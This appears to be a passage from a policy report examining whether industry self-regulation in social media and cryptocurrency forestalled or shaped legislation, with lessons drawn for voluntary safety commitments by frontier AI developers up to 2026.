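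Many people opposed the bill on free speech grounds, so these concessions can't be credited to the pledge alone. Renate Künast of the Greens thought the bill gave companies more reason to delete posts than to protect opinion, and the far-right AfD also condemned it. Human Rights Watch later called the law vague and overbroad and objected that it left users with no judicial oversight or right to appeal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany* (2018). People who welcome self-regulation because it spares the public badly made rules could reasonably cite this law as an example of such rules.

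The law didn't clearly solve the problem either. In the first half of 2018, Facebook acted on 21 percent of the items users reported under it, YouTube on 27 percent and Twitter on 11 percent, according to figures compiled by HIIG, a Berlin research institute. Users report many lawful posts, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier tests. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported items, against about 215,000 at YouTube, and in 2019 the authorities fined it two million euros for under-reporting complaints. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, found in *Tech Companies Failing To Comply With Germany’s NetzDG Law, Study Finds* that YouTube, Facebook and Instagram removed only 43.5 percent of the clearly extremist material it reported.

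### How two European codes entered the law

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to a code of conduct on hate speech with the European Commission, the EU's executive, and promised to review most reports within 24 hours. The share of reported content they removed rose from 28 percent in 2016 to 71 percent in 2020, according to Agence Europe.

The share of reported content that companies removed then fell to 62.5 percent in 2021 and was 63.6 percent in 2022. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) recorded a sharper drop in the share of reports that companies reviewed within a day, from 90 percent in 2020 to 64 percent in 2022. In 2022, YouTube removed 90 percent of reported content and Twitter removed 45 percent.

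The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a general law on online platforms, in December 2020, between the peak and the decline. One explanation for the decline, based on the deterrence model, is that firms have less reason to restrain themselves once doing so can no longer prevent a law. But the reporting organisations chose which posts to submit, and companies disputed some of their judgements, so the decline may partly reflect a different mix of cases.

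The second code, on disinformation, dates from 2018. Companies signed it "in a bid to stave off more heavy-handed regulation", according to the news report *Facebook, Google, Twitter urged by EU to do more against fake news*. *Cracking the Code*, Colliver's study of the code during the 2019 European elections, found that it had prompted progress on the transparency of political adverts but had no means of enforcement. The next year, the Commission called the code valuable but blamed its shortcomings mainly on its self-regulatory nature, according to the EEAS's *Disinformation* (2020). European media regulators had already suggested backing the code with legislation, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *ERGA report on disinformation* noted.

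If the companies signed the voluntary codes to prevent a law, they failed, because the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act imposed legal duties on the largest platforms in some of the areas the codes covered and left others to the codes.

| Voluntary promise | Position under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|
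| Make political adverts transparent | Duty to keep a public archive of all adverts (Article 39) |
| Support outside research | Duty to give qualified researchers access to data (Article 40) |
| Report on progress | Duty to publish transparency reports (Article 42) |
| Review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours | Still a voluntary code, with yearly independent audits for the largest signatories |
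| Work with fact-checkers | Still a voluntary code, with the same audits |

The last two rows fall between self-regulation and statute, an arrangement the EU later used in another form for general-purpose AI. Platforms don't have to sign a code, but the law requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission uses the codes as a benchmark for whether they have done enough. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) set this out for the disinformation code. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that a platform that refuses to take part without a good explanation may be breaking the law.

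Companies promised less once they knew that auditors would check. In early 2025, as the code was about to come under the Digital Services Act, they cut the measures they had signed up to by 31 percent, from an average of about 77 out of 132 to 53. They cut fact-checking measures by 64 percent. Google dropped all of its fact-checking measures, and every platform withdrew its promise to fund and cooperate with an independent body that would vet researchers. TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments only on condition that similar services did the same, so one more departure could lead to others. X, formerly Twitter, was the only major platform outside the code, according to Kroet (2025).

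Democracy Reporting International signed the code itself and wants strong enforcement, but it took its figures from documents that the companies had signed. These figures are some of the best evidence available that companies promise more when nobody can hold them to it. The companies gave other reasons for cutting their commitments, such as that some terms were too vague to audit or that their own tools worked better. Even after the cuts, they still had a legal duty to reduce risks.

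The hate speech code came under the Act in January 2025. In the first tests since then, the five platforms that received reports kept their promise to review most of them within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). The change brought the voluntary code closer to law and made it easier to enforce, but no more demanding, since "most" still meant at least half, as it had in the German pledge ten years earlier.

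The European law replaced Germany's stricter deadlines. It requires timely decisions on reports but sets no 24-hour limit. Google stopped applying the German act to YouTube in August 2023, according to its *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*. The effect was much like that of a federal law overriding state law in the United States.

### Meta's self-governance in the United States

In 2018, news outlets reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of the company now called Meta, suggested that something like a supreme court should decide which posts could stay up. The company then created the Oversight Board, a panel of lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians that began taking cases in 2020. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts but can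 reject its policy recommendations.

In 2019 Zuckerberg called for new laws on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Two years later he proposed to Congress that platforms keep their protection from lawsuits over users' posts only if they had systems for finding and removing illegal content. Facebook already had such systems and many smaller competitors did not, so such a rule would have raised its rivals' costs.

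Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had also agreed in 2016 to share hashes of terrorist images and videos. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets one company recognise material another has removed, without receiving the material itself. This cooperation was sensible and voluntary, but it did not stop the EU from passing a law in 2021 that makes platforms remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

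Congress has passed no comparable general law on platforms. Self-regulation is one possible reason, but the European record suggests it isn't the main one, since the companies made similar promises there and were still regulated.

The two legal explanations are stronger. Since 1996, long before any of these promises, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. The First Amendment also protects most of the hate speech that German law forbids, so Congress could not have copied the German act. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression.

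These reasons don't explain everything, because Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law, which would raise fewer free speech problems. Partisan disagreement seems to matter too. It was especially deep on content, because Democrats mostly complained that platforms removed too little and Republicans that they removed too much. Lobbying adds to the difficulty. Meta alone spent about $20 million lobbying the federal government in 2021.

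Arun (2026) argues in *Restricting Platform Creep* that the largest platforms affect debate about whether and how to regulate them, partly through their influence on universities and the press. This influence is hard to separate from self-regulation, because an oversight board of respected outsiders may both restrain a company and improve its standing among people who advise legislators.

Self-regulation might forestall a law by making voters and legislators lose interest in it. That had clearly not happened in the Senate by July 2024, when senators passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make platforms protect minors, by 91 votes to 3. On September 17 Instagram announced new restrictions on teenagers' accounts, and the next day a House committee approved a version of the bill anyway. House leaders never brought it to a vote that year, and the Speaker cited concerns about free speech.

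### What Frances Haugen's documents changed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The documents mattered partly because they let outsiders compare the company's promises with its own research.

According to an estimate in one document, Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech on the platform. In the EU's tests, it removed most of the hate speech that people reported. Both findings could be right, because the tests covered only reported posts and couldn't detect how much unreported hate speech Facebook missed. Only Facebook had the data to measure that.

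Internal research on Instagram found that about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said the app made them feel worse. Facebook replied that, for most of the other problems studied, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Other leaked documents described a programme called cross-check, which gave millions of prominent users special treatment under the platform's rules. The leak, by a staff member, gave the Oversight Board information about the programme that its own inquiries had not, and the Board concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

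Haugen testified to a US Senate subcommittee on October 5, 2021, a UK parliamentary committee on October 25 and a European Parliament committee on November 8. The UK and the EU already had legislation under way by then, so she can't have been the reason they chose to regulate.

The UK government published a draft of its Online Safety Bill in May 2021. The committee that heard Haugen reported in December and used her evidence to argue that the law should deal with how platforms design and rank content as well as with individual posts. When the government introduced the full bill in March 2022, it brought forward the date from which managers could be prosecuted for withholding information from the regulator. The final act, passed in 2023, also makes the largest platforms publish summaries of their risk assessments. Both provisions address the kind of secrecy Haugen exposed, but bereaved parents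 and children's charities were also campaigning for a stricter law.

Frances Haugen's influence on the text of the Digital Services Act is harder to identify, because the Commission's proposal of December 2020 already contained risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. She testified later, while Parliament was settling its position, and her testimony probably made these provisions harder to remove.

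In the United States, the senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months after she testified. Other members proposed bills to give researchers access to platform data and to remove Section 230 protection from some harmful recommendations. The influence of her disclosures is easier to trace in these bills than in the European laws, which did pass. Her dissent gave American legislators information and a reason to work across party lines, but they still could not get a bill through both chambers.

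### Juries and state prosecutors

The disclosures had more effect through the courts. State attorneys general, who can sue under consumer protection laws without waiting for Congress, opened a joint investigation of Instagram in November 2021. More than forty states sued Meta in 2023. They and many private plaintiffs mostly challenged Meta's product design and its statements about safety, which made it harder for the company to rely on Section 230.

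In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had addicted her as a child. In August Meta settled with prosecutors from 47 states, agreeing to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion and to change its design for underage users, according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026).

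These sums are much larger than any fine under the German act, and they show that a company faces legal risk even without a new federal statute. But the settlement came almost five years after Haugen's testimony. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! that society can't rely on fines and lawsuits after the harm has happened. Such a delay would matter even more for a technology that might cause a sudden catastrophe.

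### Khan's parallel with AI

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, criticised Meta's self-governance in a *New York Times* essay published around the start of October 2026, just after the White House accord. She wrote that the measures Meta began around 2018 "seemed more intended to forestall government scrutiny" than to oversee its behaviour. Almost a decade later, she argued, jury trials revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies was "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

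Khan sees AI companies repeating the pattern. Their leaders warn of disaster, offer to police themselves and ask for an antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she called the new voluntary commitments "laughably toothless". She wants officials to apply existing laws, including those on defective products, negligence, deception and hacking. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

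The trials support Khan's claim that Meta's self-governance failed to reveal or prevent serious harm. Her claim about the purpose of that self-governance is less certain, because she infers it from how the measures worked in practice. Members of the Oversight Board describe a somewhat different motive in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, writing that Meta "wanted out of the hotseat" after a series of scandals. A company can want someone else to take the blame for unpopular decisions without expecting this to prevent a law.

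If Meta created the Oversight Board to forestall scrutiny, it had little success. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy in 2019 and sued to break the company up in 2020. In the essay, Khan also blames campaign money, the courts and a corrupt executive branch for the failure to restrain powerful companies. Those factors could have prevented a platform law even without the board.

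Members of the Board had made the best case for it before Khan's essay appeared. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, they agree that legislation is necessary but call it insufficient, since independent oversight can go further than the baseline a law sets. This is a strong argument for speech in the United States, where the government may not decide which lawful opinions Facebook should publish, so any outside review of those decisions has to come from a private body. Without the Board, there would be no public reasoning about many of them.

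The argument is weaker for frontier AI. A rule that developers must test whether a model helps people make biological weapons raises fewer free speech problems than a rule about political posts, so Congress needs a private substitute less. Such a body also depends heavily on the company, as the Board's record shows. The Board learned the truth about cross-check from a leak, and in 2025 it criticised Meta for hastily changing its policies, including by ending its US fact-checking programme. The Cato Institute (2026), which is generally sceptical of regulation, judges that the Board has largely fallen short.

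Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and member of Meta's Oversight Board, discussed the Board as a model for AI companies in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026, *Scaling Laws*). He and his colleague Ronaldo Lemos want independent and representative overseers who apply external standards. Such a body would be better than a company assessing itself, but someone would still have to make the company hand over its evidence.

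### The same promise with and without a law

Political adverts allow a fairly direct comparison between the United States and Europe. In October 2017 three US senators introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have required large platforms to keep a public file of political adverts. Facebook and Twitter endorsed it the following April and soon opened archives voluntarily. The bill never passed. In Europe the companies promised similar transparency under the 2018 code, and the Digital Services Act then made an archive compulsory and extended it to all adverts.

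The voluntary archives may have made the American bill seem less urgent. But Republican leaders in the Senate were blocking new election laws in general, so the bill would probably have failed even without the archives. In Europe the archives showed that the rule was workable, the Commission had the power to propose a law, and the parliament was willing to pass one. Voluntary action therefore served as a template for law in Europe, but it became a substitute for law in the United States because there was no majority to pass one.

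The delay is clearest in Germany, where Maas said openly that he would wait for the tests before legislating. It lasted eighteen months at most, and it ended because he had set a deadline and an independent body was publishing the results. The European codes may have given the companies more time, since more than six years passed between the hate speech code and the Digital Services Act, but a law covering every kind of platform in 27 countries would have taken years anyway. In the United States nobody set a date by which the promises had to work, so Congress never had to decide whether they had failed.

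## Cryptocurrency: attempts to clear out scams before regulators did

On social media, much of the harm stayed hidden until an employee leaked documents. Financial fraud is easier to detect because victims usually notice that their money is gone, so outsiders could often see whether cryptocurrency companies' attempts to police themselves were working.

A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose transfers appear on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Bitcoin, the first, began in 2009. For several years, governments barely supervised its users, who tried to identify scammers themselves.

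### Forum warnings and exchange listings

Much of this happened on Bitcointalk, the main early forum. Members kept lists of thefts and frauds, posted accusations in a dedicated section, and gave one another positive or negative trust ratings. The forum's staff did not remove suspected scams, so a swindler risked little more than a warning label beside their account name. Anyone could also buy an account that already had good ratings.

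In 2011 and 2012 a Texan named Trendon Shavers used the forum to offer interest of up to 7 percent a week on bitcoin deposits. Some members called it a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. Others vouched for Shavers, and the scheme took in at least 700,000 bitcoins before collapsing in August 2012. The SEC sued in July 2013. The accusers were right, but the forum was full of accusations, and nobody there could freeze Shavers' funds.

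Developers issued warnings too. In November 2017 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote that if a company called BitConnect was offering returns of 1 percent a day, it was a Ponzi scheme. At that rate $1,000 would grow to almost $38,000 in a year. Texas regulators issued an emergency order against BitConnect in January 2018, and the company shut its lending business within two weeks.

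Exchanges, where people buy and sell tokens, had more power than forums to block scams, because a token is hard to sell if buyers can't trade it afterwards. At the start of 2018 Coinbase, the largest US exchange, offered only four tokens. But exchanges earn a fee on each trade, so a cautious one loses business to competitors that list nearly everything, and an issuer refused by one exchange could usually find another.

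An exchange could even use screening to hide evidence from regulators. In 2023 the SEC accused Bittrex, a US exchange that had listed hundreds of tokens, of getting issuers to delete public statements that might interest regulators before it would list their tokens. Bittrex settled without admitting or denying the allegation.

### How many coin offerings were frauds

In an initial coin offering (ICO), a company sells new tokens to the public to fund a project, often before it has built anything. Sellers published a whitepaper describing their plans. It resembled the prospectus for a share offering, but financial authorities did not formally approve it (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020).

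The best-known estimate of fraud in initial coin offerings (ICOs) came from Satis Group, a firm that advised on them. Its July 2018 report classed about 78 percent of ICOs as scams, according to CryptoSlate. Other estimates are far lower, mainly because their definitions of fraud differ.

| Source of estimate | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satis Group, by number of offerings | No intention of doing the work, or a reputation online as a scam | 78% |
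| Satis Group, by money raised | The same | 11% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, May 2018 | Warning signs such as copied documents or invented staff | Nearly 20% |
| Study of 45 offerings | Somebody had called the project a scam | 6.7% |
| The same study | A court had ruled it a scam | 2.2% |

The 11 percent figure, out of about $12 billion, comes from Rudz's *81% of the Initial Coin Offerings Launched Since 2017 Turned Out to Be Scams*, whose title gives a slightly higher share by number of offerings. Fintech News Singapore reported the study of 45 offerings, in which a single project, BitConnect, made up the 2.2 percent. The 2.2 percent is surely too low, because courts take years to reach a verdict and never hear about many small frauds.

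Satis Group's 78 percent is probably too high, because the firm's definition of a scam treated forum accusations as data, including those from people who held competing tokens. In *Non-Bombshell Report Finds 4 Out Of Every 5 ICOs Are A Scam*, BGR considered the firm credible because it had little to gain from damaging ICOs' reputation, but a company that sells advice on choosing offerings gains when investors fear the others. BGR also reported that the study covered only tokens with a market value above $50 million. That limit can hardly have applied to projects that Satis classed as scams before their tokens began trading, since those tokens had no market value.

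Even the 11 percent may be an overestimate. Nearly half of the money attributed to scams was the $600 million that AriseBank, a Texas company, claimed to have raised, but US prosecutors later put its investors' losses at about $4 million. Using that figure instead lowers the scams' share of the money to roughly 6 percent. Most fraudulent offerings evidently attracted very little, either because warnings worked or because the frauds were unconvincing.

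Phua, Sang and colleagues studied 5,935 offerings in *Don't trust, verify* and found that some issuers described the same offering differently on different listing websites. These offerings were more likely to be scams, and the discrepancies were unlikely to be honest mistakes. The researchers think the issuers were looking for naive investors who would not compare the sites. If so, the listing websites could have caught many of these issuers by comparing entries.

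### American industry bodies without penalties

In March 2018 Gemini, an exchange founded by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, proposed a Virtual Commodity Association. According to A&O Shearman's *Gemini Co-Founders Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss Propose Virtual Commodity Self-Regulatory Organization* (2018), the association would be an independent non-profit that required sound practices and supervised its members. Three other exchanges, Bitstamp, bitFlyer and Bittrex, joined that summer. Bloomberg's *The Biggest Digital Exchanges Are Teaming Up To Police the Crypto Space* reported that they planned their first meeting for September.

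The association's standards were to cover eight areas, including custody of customers' assets, cybersecurity and surveillance for market manipulation. But Proskauer's *Crypto Exchanges Join Virtual Commodity Association Seeking to Establish Industry Standards* notes that the association explicitly excluded tokens that count as securities, which arguably included most of those sold in ICOs. It therefore left out the part of the market with the worst fraud. Its natural supervisor, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates derivatives but could act only against fraud and manipulation in ordinary purchases of commodities. No agency ever gave the association legal power, and exchanges could stay out without losing anything their customers cared about.

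The Crypto Rating Council followed in September 2019. *Crypto consortium creates crypto classification council (aka Crypto Rating Council)* (Skevington and Bacina, 2019) lists eight founders, including Coinbase, Kraken, Circle and Bittrex. According to its website, the council scored tokens from 1 to 5 on how closely they resembled securities, using factual questions based on the Howey test. The test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, is whether people put money into a common enterprise expecting to profit from the efforts of others.

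Bitcoin, Litecoin, Monero and Dai scored 1 in the first ratings, while EOS, Stellar and Tezos scored 3.75 and XRP scored 4, according to The Block's *Coinbase, Kraken and others develop a system to rate cryptocurrencies*. The scores measured legal risk, so a fraudulent token could score 1 if it was not an investment contract, and an honest start-up's token could score 5. The council did not name any token with a 5 at its launch. A public warning would have been most useful for those tokens, but it would also have shown the SEC which exchanges were selling them.

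The council's scores did not bind its members. Coinbase wrote that members would make "their own, independent business decisions" about which tokens to support (The Daily Hodl, *Coinbase and Kraken Form New Crypto Ratings System*, 2019). The SEC used the scores against Coinbase in a 2023 lawsuit, alleging that the exchange had listed tokens with high scores and so knew the risk it was taking.

Neither body had a broad membership. Bittrex was the only exchange that both joined the first and helped found the second. Binance, which became the world's largest exchange in 2018, did not help found either.

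Advertising platforms, which were outside the industry, imposed a harsher penalty. Facebook banned adverts for cryptocurrencies and ICOs in January 2018, and Google and Twitter announced similar bans in March. Sellers needed publicity and had no real way to appeal. But the platforms knew little about individual tokens, so they banned honest exchanges along with swindlers, and Facebook began readmitting approved advertisers within five months. ICO fundraising fell sharply later that year, though the effect of the bans is hard to separate from that of falling prices and SEC lawsuits.

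### Japan gives an industry body legal power

Japan legislated before its industry organised. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins. Japan introduced a licence for exchanges in April 2017 and granted it to eleven that September, according to Finance Magnates' *Japanese Self-Regulatory Crypto Association Seeks Official Recognition*.

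In January 2018 thieves took about $530 million in tokens from Coincheck, an exchange operating while its licence application was pending. Coincheck promised to repay victims 81 cents on the dollar. Japan's sixteen licensed exchanges then formed the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association to restore confidence (TokenPost, *Japan's FSA officially recognizes crypto exchange group JVCEA as self-regulatory body*, 2018).

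Japan's Financial Services Agency accredited the association on October 24, 2018, and the association's first rules took effect the same day, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency Accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018). By then a second exchange had lost about $60 million to thieves. The association could set rules on customers' assets and money laundering, and punish exchanges that broke them. A senior official told reporters that it was better for experts than bureaucrats to write the rules in such a fast-moving industry, according to Oman Observer's *Japan grants cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status* (2018). Since 2020 the agency has been able to refuse a licence to an exchange that neither joins the association nor adopts equivalent rules.

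This is supervised self-regulation, and its record is mixed. Exchanges complained that the association took too long to approve new tokens, and in 2022 it introduced a faster procedure for well-known ones. The agency criticised the association for poor management and for delays in writing anti-money-laundering rules. In May 2024 thieves took about $300 million from DMM Bitcoin, a licensed exchange, which covered its customers' losses and later closed.

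After the exchange FTX failed in November 2022, its Japanese customers could withdraw their assets from February 2023, while most customers elsewhere waited until 2025. This was mainly because a Japanese law made exchanges keep customers' assets separate from their own. The industry's expertise was useful for detailed rules, but the most important protection in a collapse came from legislation.

### US enforcement and the fall of FTX

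In a July 2017 report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, the SEC concluded that tokens could be securities, which meant that sellers had to register them and make the disclosures required of companies selling shares. The SEC began suing over fraudulent ICOs that September, and later brought cases against companies accused only of failing to register. On September 30, 2019, the day the Crypto Rating Council announced itself, the SEC fined the company behind EOS $24 million for an unregistered offering.

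Guseva (2024) argues in *Decentralized Markets and Self-Regulation* that US agencies were trying to force crypto exchanges into the system of self-regulatory bodies they had built for older markets. She agrees that crypto needs formal self-regulation but thinks the old model doesn't account for how the technology differs. She proposes two tiers, in which exchanges police their own markets and a separate body works on policy. A fund connected with Ripple, the company most closely associated with XRP, helped pay for the research.

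Before its collapse, FTX was the crypto industry's most effective advocate in Washington. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, testified to Congress, gave heavily to politicians and supported a bill to put exchanges under the CFTC. In October 2022 he published voluntary standards for the industry to follow until a law passed. FTX went bankrupt three weeks later with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence (*Preventing Another FTX*, 2025). The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Crypto Is a Fraud on the Public* reports that FTX had offered a million dollars to Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, and calls the offer a bribe.

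The collapse stalled the bill that FTX had backed but had less influence on Europe's main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), because negotiators had already agreed on the text in June 2022. MiCA requires exchanges to obtain a licence and makes issuers legally responsible for what they write in whitepapers. The European Commission had proposed it in 2020, partly in response to Facebook's plan for its own currency.

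US policy became more favorable to the industry after the 2024 elections. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in early 2025. On July 18, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first comprehensive federal framework for payment stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. That month the House also passed the CLARITY Act, a broader bill that would divide oversight of the rest of the market between the SEC and the CFTC, by 294 votes to 134.

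The CLARITY Act then stalled in the Senate. A vote to take it up on September 15, 2026 failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). Banks and crypto companies had fought over whether stablecoin holders could receive rewards, but The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026) explains that the decisive dispute was over the Trump family's crypto wealth. Many Democrats wanted stricter ethics rules than Republicans would accept. Horsford and Gottheimer hope to pass a new version in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

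Meanwhile, the SEC and CFTC are writing their own rules. Senator-elect Andy Barr has urged them to use the stalled bill as a blueprint, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026). The industry may therefore get much of what it wanted from the bill even if Congress never passes it.

### Did the clean-up fail, or did it buy time?

The idea that regulators stepped in because the industry failed to clean up fits Japan fairly well. Large losses there led first to licensing and then to an accredited association. It fits the United States less well, because the industry had hardly begun to organise when regulators stepped in. The SEC published its report on The DAO almost eight months before Gemini proposed its association.

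Removing every scam would not have kept the SEC away either, because it accused many issuers of selling securities without registering them, and honest issuers had done this too. The agency was applying statutes from the 1930s, so self-regulation had no new law to prevent. In the deterrence model, firms face no restrictions until citizens campaign for a law, but crypto companies were already restricted and needed Congress to change the law.

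The timing also counts against the idea that the clean-up delayed regulation and then led to favourable law. The SEC kept suing throughout the years when the two American bodies were supposed to be showing that the industry could govern itself. The change came after crypto companies and investors had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections and a president with crypto businesses of his own had taken office. The spending and the new president explain the GENIUS Act better than the rating scheme, which most voters had never heard of.

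The Crypto Rating Council may have helped in a smaller way, by promoting the idea that tokens fall on a scale and many are not securities. In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC jointly classed 18 tokens as digital commodities, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* (2026). One was XRP, which the council had scored 4 out of 5 for resemblance to a security. The agencies thus treated XRP more leniently than the council had, which suggests that politics and court rulings mattered more than the council's analysis.

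By then the main companies wanted legislation. A White House adviser said the CLARITY Act would give the industry roughly 90 percent of what it needed. Crypto Valley Journal's *US Senate Banking Committee advances Clarity Act in 15-9 vote* reports that Coinbase temporarily withdrew its support when negotiators considered banning interest on stablecoins, and that two senators brokered a compromise. Dissent gave Coinbase leverage over the text of the bill, which makes this a less flattering example of company disagreement than supporters of the second answer usually have in mind.

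Brookings' *Protecting the American public from crypto risks and harms* warns that when an industry gains political influence and rules are relaxed, risk-taking often increases and the public bears the consequences. If that happens with cryptocurrency, the absence of a statute will be a poor measure of whether the industry escaped regulation, because permissive rules can benefit it as much as no rules.

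### Whether open quarrels exposed fraud

Bitcoin developers, exchanges and token issuers argued in public for years, and some were eager to expose one another. Their clearest success was the exposure of FTX. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance announced that his company would sell its holdings of that token, and complained about people who lobbied against others in the industry. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

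Binance, a rival with a grudge, and a news site had exposed in nine days what regulators had missed. Binance was not a trustworthy informant. A year later it pleaded guilty to breaking US money-laundering rules and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. This is roughly what Krishna and Morgan's model of opposing experts would predict. An untrustworthy accuser can still be useful if other people can check the accusation.

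Many quarrels were less informative. Some Bitcoin developers and investors called almost every other token a scam, and they stood to gain if buyers abandoned those tokens for bitcoin. Regulators learn little from someone who accuses honest and dishonest projects alike. Buterin's warning about BitConnect was more useful because it identified a promised return that no legitimate business could pay. Texas acted two months later, but it is unclear whether the warning contributed, because agencies rarely disclose what started an investigation.

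Refusing to cooperate could also attract regulators' attention. When New York's attorney general sent questionnaires to thirteen exchanges in April 2018, Kraken publicly refused to answer. That September, the attorney general published a report warning customers about the exchanges that had refused, and referred Kraken and two others to the state's financial regulator.

### The comparison with AI

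Critics have compared AI executives to Bankman-Fried, but they disagree about what he did. *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, an opinion article by the international policy director of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, groups him with executives who argue that they are best placed to regulate their own technology. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, a From the New World blog post hostile to AI regulation, describes an "SBF strategy" of asking Congress for strict rules that hurt competitors. The post cites FTX's early investment in Anthropic as evidence that the strategy passed from crypto to AI.

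Both descriptions have some basis, since Bankman-Fried promoted voluntary standards and a federal bill at the same time. His case suggests that companies may offer self-regulation to influence which law passes, not only to prevent one.

*What Crypto Can Learn From AI About Getting Its Way in Washington*, published by CoinDesk in September 2023, contrasted crypto, which had failed to turn its popularity into influence, with the AI companies, which had met with senators and reached a voluntary agreement with the government. Less than two years later, crypto had a federal statute that it had lobbied for, so good relations and a voluntary pledge were evidently not the only way to get results.

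Steele (2026) draws on finance more generally in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* and concludes that industry bodies could only ever be one part of AI regulation. Japan's experience supports this, because its cryptocurrency industry association worked under a licensing law and an agency that could overrule it.

Cryptocurrency differs most from frontier AI in the kind of harm involved. An investor in a fraudulent token can usually lose only the amount invested, and can sometimes recover it through a court or from a solvent company. Coincheck and DMM Bitcoin could repair some of the damage afterward, but a developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic could not.

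Misconduct is also harder to detect in AI than in crypto. Crypto investigators can follow stolen tokens on a public ledger, and Alston (2023) notes that such records have supported prosecutions years after a theft. AI has no such record, so a false promise about safety could go unnoticed for much longer than one about returns. But an AI industry body would at least know whom it had to police, whereas crypto had thousands of token issuers, many of them anonymous.

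## The United States federal record on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

The federal government has made three main voluntary arrangements with frontier AI developers. In 2023, companies made commitments to the White House. In June 2026, President Trump invited them to let the government test new models before release, and in September 2026, six companies signed the safety accord. If such arrangements forestall legislation, bills that were advancing beforehand should stall, be narrowed or lose sponsors afterwards, without another obvious cause.

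### Commitments meant to last until regulation

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made the eight commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They agreed to have experts attack their models to look for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws, help users recognise AI-generated images and audio, and publish a report on each major new model. The last two commitments, to research social harms and to use AI on problems such as cancer, restrained the companies very little.

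The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. That September, eight more companies accepted the same clause in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024. The administration described the July pledge as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". But it set no date for those obligations and, unlike the German government with the social media companies, announced no tests of whether firms were complying.

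Little federal legislation was close to passing in July 2023, so the voluntary pledges had little to forestall. The administration was already drafting an executive order, which President Biden signed 101 days after the first pledge. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on a Korean War law about industrial production for national defence. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. A compulsory duty on part of the same subject therefore followed the first voluntary arrangement fairly quickly.

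Congress moved more slowly. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing developers of advanced models, while Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited executives and critics to a series of private forums. The resulting roadmap, published in May 2024, mostly recommended research funding and left safety rules to committees. The commitments may have made legislation seem less urgent, but most senators had also only just begun to study the subject.

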